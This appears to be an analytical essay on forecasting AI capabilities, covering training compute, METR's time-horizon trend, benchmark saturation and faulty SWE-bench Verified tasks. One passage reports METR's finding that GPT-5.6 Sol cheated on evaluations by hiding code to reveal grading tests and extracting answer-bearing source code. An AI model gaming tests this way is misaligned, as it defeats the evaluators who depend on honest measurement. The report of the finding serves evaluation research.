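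The old relationship may still hold for pre-training alone. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a line through eight of Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as its pre-training compute implied. That calculation assumes GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, but Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates imply only about three times as much. If Epoch AI is right, GPT-4.5 did better than the line predicts, and something besides scale must have improved.

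Such disagreements are hard to settle because developers now publish so little. Epoch AI's 2025 list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For several others, including GPT-4o, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. These estimates are useful for a rough ranking, but not for testing whether compute predicts scores, because Epoch AI derived them by assuming that it does.

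### Total compute

The usual reply is that training compute figures cover only the final run, while total development compute kept growing. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of the 2024 spending paid for the final runs of released models.

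Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity OpenAI uses for research, training and serving customers, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The total rose from 103,000 at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) at the end of 2025, or about fourfold a year. More recently, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists Anthropic's spending on compute as growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's as growing threefold.

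These figures make it hard to argue that GPT-5 marked the end of scaling, but they don't fix the old method of forecasting from FLOP per run. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served customers, and most of the rest probably went to experiments, so nobody can assign a definite share to one model. Even a single run's compute is unclear when a company uses a large model to write training data for a small one, because the small model's total might or might not include the compute used to train the large one. A forecaster who switches from FLOP per run to chips per company needs a new formula linking chips to scores, and has to test it from scratch.

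Epoch AI expected the 2025 dip in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, compute for reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would reach the same level in eight months, and further growth would then make the total much larger. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Scoring that forecast requires an estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute that is not based on its benchmark results.

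Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six times), a doubling every 5.2 months. But a September 2026 copy of its summary still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known run. If nobody had trained a larger model by then, the compute used in the largest run would have grown only about 3.2 times a year on average since GPT-3, which is below that interval. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI fits its trend to the five largest models at each date. Developers may also well have trained larger models without disclosing them, in which case the trend could still hold.

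Even if the trend has held so far, it will be hard to sustain. The computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing about 2.5 times a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about 5 times a year. If both rates continued, the largest run would need about twice as large a share of new chips each year. Companies can avoid this for a while by training for longer, which has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects that this growth could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer.

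## The trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

A forecast based on training compute has to convert compute into ability. Extrapolating the time horizon avoids that step because METR directly measures how long a task a model can complete. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the method, that the AI Futures Project has called the time horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

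### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours.

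METR paid skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and offered bonuses for success and speed. Its own staff timed the shortest ones. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeeded in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks without usable times, the researchers estimated the length.

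Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and σ is the sigmoid function from the two-step method. For each model, the fit finds β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so p is 50%.

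Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.7, with logarithms to base 2. A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(1.4), or about 80%. Its chance on a four-hour task is about 20%. These figures are close to those for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

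Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons over time. From 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. By extrapolating this trend, they estimated that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

Kwa and colleagues originally fitted only models from 2023 onwards, which gave a similar doubling time of 191 days but with very wide error bars. They then wrote the shortest tasks to measure older models such as GPT-2. The older results fell close to the line extended backwards, which works like a backtest in reverse. Models from 2024 alone gave a much shorter doubling time of 104 days, but they had little confidence in that figure because it came from so few models.

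### The revisions of 2026

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, which had only a small effect on the horizons.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, 2026 tasks |
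|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the 2026 figure for the whole period reuses their old values.)

The new tasks made recent growth look faster because they lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new set better overall, but part of the drop in doubling time from 109 to 89 days comes from the choice of tasks.

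The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, even though METR now had results for most of 2025. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours since 2019, so one fast year has little effect on the slope of the whole line. A forecaster who looks only at the long-run figure could miss a change of pace for a year or more.

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At one doubling every 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress.

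### Testing the seven-month trend

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, just before METR published its trend. The model's horizon is 56 minutes on the original tasks and 60 on the 2026 tasks. The table projects each value forward, doubling it every 212 days, and compares the results with the horizons of three later models. Times are in minutes, with METR's 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Forecast, original tasks | Measured, original tasks | Forecast, 2026 tasks | Measured, 2026 tasks |
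|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 66 | 94 (48–165) | 71 | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 96 | 138 (68–281) | 103 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 137 | 289 (110–1,268) | 146 | 320 (170–729) |

All three forecasts are too low. They fall inside the measured intervals on the original tasks but just below them on the 2026 tasks. The original tasks are a fairer test of the forecasts, because nobody in early 2025 could have forecast results on tasks that METR had not yet chosen. METR judged that growth during 2025, measured on the original tasks, was consistent with the earlier trend.

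That judgement is generous, because the intervals overstate the uncertainty about growth. Much of the uncertainty is about whether METR's tasks are unusually easy or hard for their length, which would shift the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 in the same direction. The ratio between the two horizons is therefore more certain than either horizon. On both sets of tasks, the horizon grew about fivefold in nine months, doubling roughly every 114 days.

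The forecasts would have been even lower if they had started from the fitted line, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above it. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that AI would reach a one-month horizon in late 2029. Counting back from that date at 212 days per doubling puts the line at roughly 1.2 to 1.7 hours in November 2025. Opus 4.5 reached 4.8 hours on the original tasks, about three to four times the line's value.

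The 104-day rate from the 2024 models would have been much more accurate. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gives 345 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, compared with 289 measured. Kwa and colleagues had good reason to prefer the long-run rate, because it came from more models over six years. But they suspected it was too slow, because developers had begun training models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions.

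Opus 4.5's time horizon was twice the forecast at 50% success but a quarter below it at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 213 days at that success rate, which predicts about 36 minutes when extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes.

The shape of METR's curve may explain part of the shortfall. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even if it does no worse on easy ones. The shortfall was also gone by May 2026, when the 80% record was 3 hours 6 minutes on the new tasks and the trend implied about an hour.

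### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5 and a week after METR published the 89-day doubling time. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a 212-day doubling time predicts 6.8 hours for Opus 4.6, and an 89-day doubling time predicts 9.4. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, above both predictions but closer to the second.

The result can't show which rate is right, because both forecasts are inside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The starting value also predates the March correction, while the 12-hour estimate came after it. If the correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 by the full 20%, the forecasts would be 5.4 and 7.5 hours. In Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's David Rein stresses that the measurement is extremely noisy. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact.

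If 12 hours is about right, the paper's forecast for a one-month (167-hour) horizon looks too late. Even if the horizon doubled only every 212 days, it would reach 167 hours by April 2028, before the earliest date in the paper's range. If it doubled every 89 days, it would reach that length in January 2027. If the true value was 5.3 hours, the horizon would reach one month at the end of 2028 at the slower rate, just inside the range.

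These dates also assume that growth doesn't slow down. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on compute. Companies could increase that share quickly while it was small, but they can't keep doing so once it is most of the total.

### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

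METR needs both tasks that a model usually fails and tasks that it usually completes to estimate the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Few of its tasks are still hard enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more. If a model completes nearly all the shorter tasks, its estimated horizon depends on those five and on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated a month after its release. The result for Claude Mythos Preview and Cotra's forecast of 24 hours both lie in this unreliable range.

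A different problem arose in June, when METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same basic harness. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR estimated the horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. Counting a run with cheating as a success instead of a failure raises the estimate. The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, which would take over 13 months even if the horizon doubled every 89 days. According to The Decoder, METR considers none of the estimates reliable, though it doesn't believe the model was far ahead of other leading models.

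METR has since used other kinds of tasks. It used five to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September, including a limited-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible (METR, 2026). On 20 November it published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

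### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, called the chart's premise flawed in *The latest AI scaling graph* because he found it odd to rate a problem's difficulty by how long an expert takes to solve it. On METR's tasks, though, difficulty for AI is closely related to how long people take. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time people took explained about 83% of the variation in how often models succeeded.

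The relationship between a task's length and its difficulty is weaker for some lengths than for others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer.

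The resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 20-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their spline model on tasks that they had not used to fit it. They sorted METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitted the model to four and predicted the results in the fifth, then repeated this for each group. Keeping each family in one group meant that the model was not tested on near-copies of the tasks used to fit it. Both versions of the spline model beat the straight-line model on all 12 scoring measures, which included variants of the Brier score.

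Much of the spline's improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest systems, the spline and straight-line models are nearly identical, so using the spline would probably change the results of the tests on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 very little. Nguyen and Fithian tested the spline on held-out tasks, not on later models, so their better scores don't show that it would forecast the next model's horizon more accurately.

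Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They estimated a general ability score for each system and found that, after rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability on its tasks well, even where it misstates how long a task a system can handle. But they see no reason why the straight-line relationship must continue for tasks longer than a day. If the difficulty curve flattens there, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little gain in ability. If it steepens, horizons could stall while models keep improving.

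### Criticisms of the data and METR's replies

METR has timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In his note for METR, Kwa accepts that the shortage of long tasks is becoming a problem. He still trusts the long-run doubling time because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in those lengths barely change the slope of the trend.

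That reply works less well for recent growth, as Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out. Suppose the estimated lengths of the long tasks are all 50% too high, and this inflates the horizon of Opus 4.5 by the same proportion. Correcting the error would remove about 0.6 of a doubling. Horizons have doubled roughly 13 times since GPT-2, so the long-run doubling time would increase by only about 5%. But they doubled only 2.4 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, so the doubling time for that period would rise from 113 days to about 149.

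Witkin objects that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample of people. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, but only a few per task. METR also leaves out failed attempts, and counting them would make tasks look longer. On the other hand, Kwa says top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired. In a small experiment on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

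Such errors matter much less for a forecast's date if they affect all tasks equally. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving every horizon would delay the date when AI reaches a one-month horizon by about 0.6 years, while halving the growth rate would delay it by 4.8 years. If METR's tasks are really half as long as it estimated, that delays the forecast by one doubling time. To change the date more than that, a critic has to show that the error grows with task length or over time.

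Marcus also criticises the 50% standard in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos result. He argues that succeeding half the time isn't reliable performance, and that METR's tasks would still be hard enough if it required 80% or 95% success. Kwa agrees that some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, METR would have to put even a perfect model's 99% horizon at zero.

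The objection that could most change a forecast is that the tasks are unrealistic. They are self-contained, a program can score them, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and they don't require working with other people. To test whether this matters, Kwa and colleagues counted how many of 16 "messy" features each task had, such as a limited resource or a situation that changes in real time. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But success rates rose about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones, which suggests that messiness shortens horizons without slowing their growth.

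This evidence doesn't extend to the messiest work. The tasks had an average of 3.2 of the 16 features, and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Horizons also differ between fields. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. They were growing exponentially in other fields too.

Naam, who found slower growth in the real tasks of OpenAI's staff, also cites internal data from Google and says the gap between such work and extrapolations of METR's chart is widening. If he is right, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles more slowly in real work than on METR's tasks, and adjusting the extrapolations by a constant factor would not correct them. The companies' data don't directly test METR's trend, because staff choose which work to give to AI and may give it harder tasks as it improves.

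## How quickly benchmarks were exhausted

METR had to look for new kinds of task because models had nearly exhausted its old ones. Models also exhaust benchmarks with a fixed set of questions, but published accounts differ on how long this takes. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), opens with the claim that tests meant to be challenging for years are now saturated in months. A few pages later, the chapter puts the useful life of harder tests at a few years. The accounts differ partly because people count different things as saturation.

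### Three ways to define saturation

The simplest definition of exhaustion is a fixed threshold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* treats 90% as the score above which a benchmark stops separating models. A threshold is easy to write into a forecasting question. But 90% may be out of reach on a benchmark with many faulty questions, and on a very large benchmark the gap between 91% and 94% can still reflect a real difference between models.

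The same paper also measures the spread of scores among models released at about the same time, and counts a benchmark as saturated when the spread approaches zero. This works at any score level, but models can also all score about 20% because they fail the same hard questions, and a new training method may then widen the spread again.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require both conditions. A benchmark is saturated if its top models are statistically alike and their scores are near the highest that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, on a benchmark of n questions:

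E² = [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n

S = exp(−(s₁ − s₅)² / E²)

E estimates how much two scores could differ by chance. S runs from 0 to 1, and Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when S is at least 0.7. The table applies the formula to two benchmarks, using scores Stanford HAI lists for early 2026. MMLU-Pro is the harder successor to MMLU, with ten options per question.

| | SWE-bench Verified | MMLU-Pro |
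|---|---|---|
| Best score | 76.8% | 91.2% |
| Gap between first and fifth | 4.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Questions | 500 | about 12,000 |
| Index | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Index with n in place of √n | 0.12 | almost 0 |

MMLU-Pro is saturated by the 90% threshold, but SWE-bench Verified isn't. The index instead classifies SWE-bench Verified as saturated, because chance can easily produce a four-point gap on its 500 tasks, and MMLU-Pro as unsaturated.

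The last row is a reason not to rely too heavily on the index. The usual formula for sampling error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. When they divided by n instead, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five.

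The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling and the formula can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

### What predicts saturation

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, then added other widely cited benchmarks and some to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. Every benchmark had to be text-only, with a clear scoring method and reasonably current results. The final sample had 60 benchmarks, which 23 researchers annotated for 14 properties.

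Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old. That trend is weak and not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included all the properties.

The result for size is less informative than it looks because the index formula includes the number of questions. If two benchmarks have the same top scores, the larger one automatically gets a lower index. Doubling the number of questions does make the measurement finer, but nothing here shows that models will take longer to reach the top.

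The estimated effect of a benchmark's age may be too small. Developers stop reporting results on a benchmark once it no longer helps them, and the sample excludes benchmarks without current results. The old benchmarks in the sample are therefore probably the ones that lasted.

Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Open-ended questions held up no better than multiple choice. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to hold up better than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Keeping the test questions private showed no clear benefit either, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, far too few to rule out a benefit. But expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

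Akhtar and colleagues assessed the benchmarks at a single point in time and did not follow each one from launch to saturation, so forecasters can't use the results to estimate a benchmark's expected lifetime. As a rough base rate, a benchmark in regular use that resembles those in the sample has a little under an even chance of being saturated before it is two years old.

### Dated score histories

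Individual histories show how much the pace varies.

| Benchmark | Earlier record | Later record | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, November 2024 | 80.9%, end of 2025 | 13 months |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |
| FrontierMath | 2%, late 2024 | 40.7%, end of 2025 | 13 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10%, 2024 | 38.3%, 2025 | about a year |
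| ARC-AGI-2 | launched in 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 | 14 months at most |

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from dozens of academic subjects. ARC-AGI-2 consists of grid puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples. Much of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 came from one system, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 45.1% as a preview and 84.6% in its February version. The fifth-best result was then 68.8%, so the benchmark still clearly separated the top models even though the best score was close to 90%.

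OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and judged it exhausted 18 months later, announcing in February 2026 that it would stop reporting scores on it. The recorded forecasts implied that it would be exhausted sooner. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was a score of 88%, and *AI 2027* predicted 85% by the middle of that year.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake on FrontierMath, which most of the LEAP experts expected to last beyond 2030. By OpenAI's account, a model had reached around 80% on Tier 4, the hardest tier, by September 2026. Forecasters had therefore underestimated how long a benchmark would last when models already solved more than half its tasks, and overestimated how long one would last when it looked almost impossible. Two cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but these errors are what we would expect from people who judge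 a benchmark's remaining life by how hard it looks today.

### Fitting a sigmoid to SWE-bench Verified

Formulas also have trouble predicting how long a benchmark will last, because they need a ceiling as well as a growth rate. SWE-bench Verified has enough dated records for a small backtest. Counting in months from the end of November 2024, the record was 55% at month 0, 62% at month 1 and 65.4% at month 4. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports 74.9% at month 8, and Stanford HAI reports 77.2% for a model released at month 10. The scores come from different test setups, so a point or two of any rise may not be progress. The backtest uses these scores to predict the record at month 13, the end of 2025, which was 80.9%.

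If the ceiling K is not 100%, the logistic conversion becomes ln(p / (K − p)), and the rest of the fit is unchanged. At the end of December 2024, a forecaster had only the first two scores. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve through them reaches 98% a year later, a much worse forecast than the survey's 88%. Adding the April score lowers the forecast to 82%.

The table shows the fit repeated with several ceilings, first for the three early scores (months 0, 1 and 4) and then for the three middle ones (months 4, 8 and 10). The last column gives the date when the curve reaches 95% of its ceiling, a stand-in for saturation.

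| Scores used | Ceiling | Largest miss on those scores | Forecast for end of 2025 | Reaches 95% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 2.1 points | 70% | April 2025 |
| Early | 90% | 2.6 points | 80% | August 2026 |
| Early | 100% | 2.6 points | 82% | March 2027 |
| Middle | 80% | 0.1 points | 79% | August 2025 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.6 points | 81% | May 2026 |
| Middle | 100% | 0.8 points | 82% | March 2027 |

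In April 2025, the curve with a 70% ceiling fitted slightly better than the other two, but models passed 70% within four months. By the end of September, the curve with an 80% ceiling fitted almost perfectly, and models passed 80% before the end of the year. Each time, progress had slowed a little towards the end of the data, and a curve with a low ceiling fits any such slowdown as the start of a plateau.

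The forecasts for the end of 2025 are good if the ceiling is 90% or 100%. All four land within two points of the result. But the saturation dates from the same fits run from May 2026 to March 2027, and the low ceilings would put saturation in 2025. Waiting for the middle scores didn't narrow this range, although those scores lie much closer to the curves. So a forecaster could say roughly where the record would be in a few months without having much idea when the benchmark would run out. (Even the good part may owe something to leakage in the choice of ceilings.)

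*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* estimates the ceiling from the data. The paper fits three curves to the record scores on each of five benchmarks: a logistic curve (the symmetrical sigmoid used above), a Gompertz curve (which takes longer to level off than to get going), and a straight line. It selects the curve with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters.

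| Benchmark | Record scores | Selected curve | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 8 | Logistic | 92% |
| HumanEval | 10 | Gompertz | 104% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | Straight line | None |
| MATH | 9 | Straight line | None |

A ceiling of 104% is impossible, and a straight line eventually passes 100% too. The fitted ceiling of 92% for GPQA Diamond is more plausible, but Stanford HAI already reports a score of 93% for 2025. The one-point difference could be measurement noise, but it still means the fitted ceiling was not an upper limit.

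The choice between curves is also very close. On MMLU the AIC is 25.9 for the logistic curve, 26.1 for the Gompertz and 27.0 for the straight line, so seven scores are barely enough to distinguish a benchmark levelling off at 94% from one with no ceiling. Each S-curve has four adjustable parameters, which leaves little data to test it with.

### Faulty questions and corrected sets

Outside information about a benchmark's questions can help more than a better-fitting curve in determining the highest achievable score. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the audited tasks (59.4%).

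Most of the faults were in the hidden tests used to judge whether a model's fix is correct. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, a fix had to use a particular implementation to pass. One test, for example, imports a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

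The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI had picked as most likely to be broken. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the record of 80.9% would mean solving 97% of the solvable tasks. That would explain much of why the record fell short of the survey's forecast, whereas Epoch AI's lower estimate of faulty questions would not.

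A lower ceiling also makes progress appear faster. Between August 2025 and February 2026 the record rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. That is a gain of 0.35 on the logistic scale if the ceiling is 100%, but 1.25, about three and a half times as much, if the ceiling is 83.6%. The apparent slowdown on the chart could therefore have been rapid progress on the tasks that worked.

However, 83.6% can't be a hard limit, since the models Epoch AI tested had between them solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's second finding helps explain this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's later release notes.

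OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, so those tasks were evidently in their training data.

Broken tests flatten the curve too early, and memorised answers push it up again when models may not have become any better at programming. A forecaster can't correct for both just by moving the ceiling, because the amount of memorisation differs from model to model.

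OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it found less memorisation there. The highest score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, about the level at which OpenAI had abandoned the earlier benchmark. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, checking models' attempts and failure traces for signs of faulty tasks. A forecaster who fits a curve to those eight months gets a steeper trend than before, but has the same problem until the faulty tasks are removed.

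Correcting a benchmark also makes it harder to score forecasts already on record. Epoch AI has issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, for example. Suppose a set of 50 problems has five wrong answer keys, and a model solves 40 of the 45 problems with correct keys and four of the other five. It scores 80% with the old keys and 88% with the corrected ones. Plotting both scores on one line would show eight points of progress, even though the model hasn't changed. A forecast made before the correction should be scored on the old set, or the forecasting question should include a rule for converting scores from the start.

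Changes to the test software can break a series of scores in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, an upgrade in February 2026 raised models' scores significantly, and the page's standard chart now leaves out all earlier results.

### What the AI Index can and can't settle

The AI Index seems convenient for checking old forecasts because it puts many benchmarks in one document every year. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* is the ninth edition, published in April 2026, and the raw data behind its charts are public. The team takes benchmark scores from leaderboards, public repositories and companies' own announcements, and assumes the companies' figures are accurate.

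The scores describe the state of the field in early 2026. Many charts stop in February or March, while others give one value per year. A yearly value is enough to check a forecast of the same measure for the end of 2025, but not to date a record to within a few months. The chart for Humanity's Last Exam has just two points, and a sigmoid with a fixed ceiling can be fitted exactly to both.

Figures can also change after an edition is finished, or differ within it. The 2026 edition gives 66.3% as the best result on OSWorld, the figure that Epoch AI first used for the AI Digest survey and later corrected to 72.6%. It gives the best score on a test of reading clocks as 50.1% in one place and 50.6% in another. A discrepancy like the second matters only if a question's threshold falls between the two figures. A backtest needs to use the edition that was available at its cut-off date.

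The most misleading number in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) is for SWE-bench Verified. The report's web page has performance rising from 60% to near 100% in a single year, and The Decoder (2026) repeated this. The AI Digest survey had recorded 80.9% as the outcome on the same benchmark at the end of 2025. The near-100% and 80.9% figures can't both be the share of tasks solved.

They aren't. The full report words the same finding as "near 100% of meeting the human baseline", and the chapter on technical performance explains the calculation. For that chart, Stanford HAI divides the best model's score in each year by a human score on the same benchmark. A value of 100% therefore means that the model did as well as people, whatever share of the tasks that was. The same chapter also has a chart of raw scores, and there the best result on SWE-bench Verified is 76.8%. (That chart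 includes only models tested with one simple agent program, which is why it falls below 80.9%.)

The human baseline must then be well below 100% of the tasks. If the best 2025 score in the comparison was 80.9%, and this was just under 100% of the baseline, the baseline is slightly above 81%. The starting value of 60% would then correspond to about 49% of tasks solved in 2024. But AI Digest had accepted a score of 62% for December of that year, which is about 77% of such a baseline. On AI Digest's figures, models gained 23 points relative to the human baseline in 2025 rather than 40, so the Index's chart may exaggerate how fast scores rose as well as how high.

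A reader who accepted the web page's result of 100% would also conclude that the survey's median forecast of 88% was 12 points too low, when it was 7 points too high.

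## Combining benchmarks into one index, and the limits of comparison

Stanford HAI put different benchmarks on one chart by dividing each score by a human score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, instead uses only the models' scores to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index has no maximum, so forecasters can keep extrapolating it after models reach the top score on any single benchmark.

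### How overlapping models link old and new tests

One formula predicts every model's score on every benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

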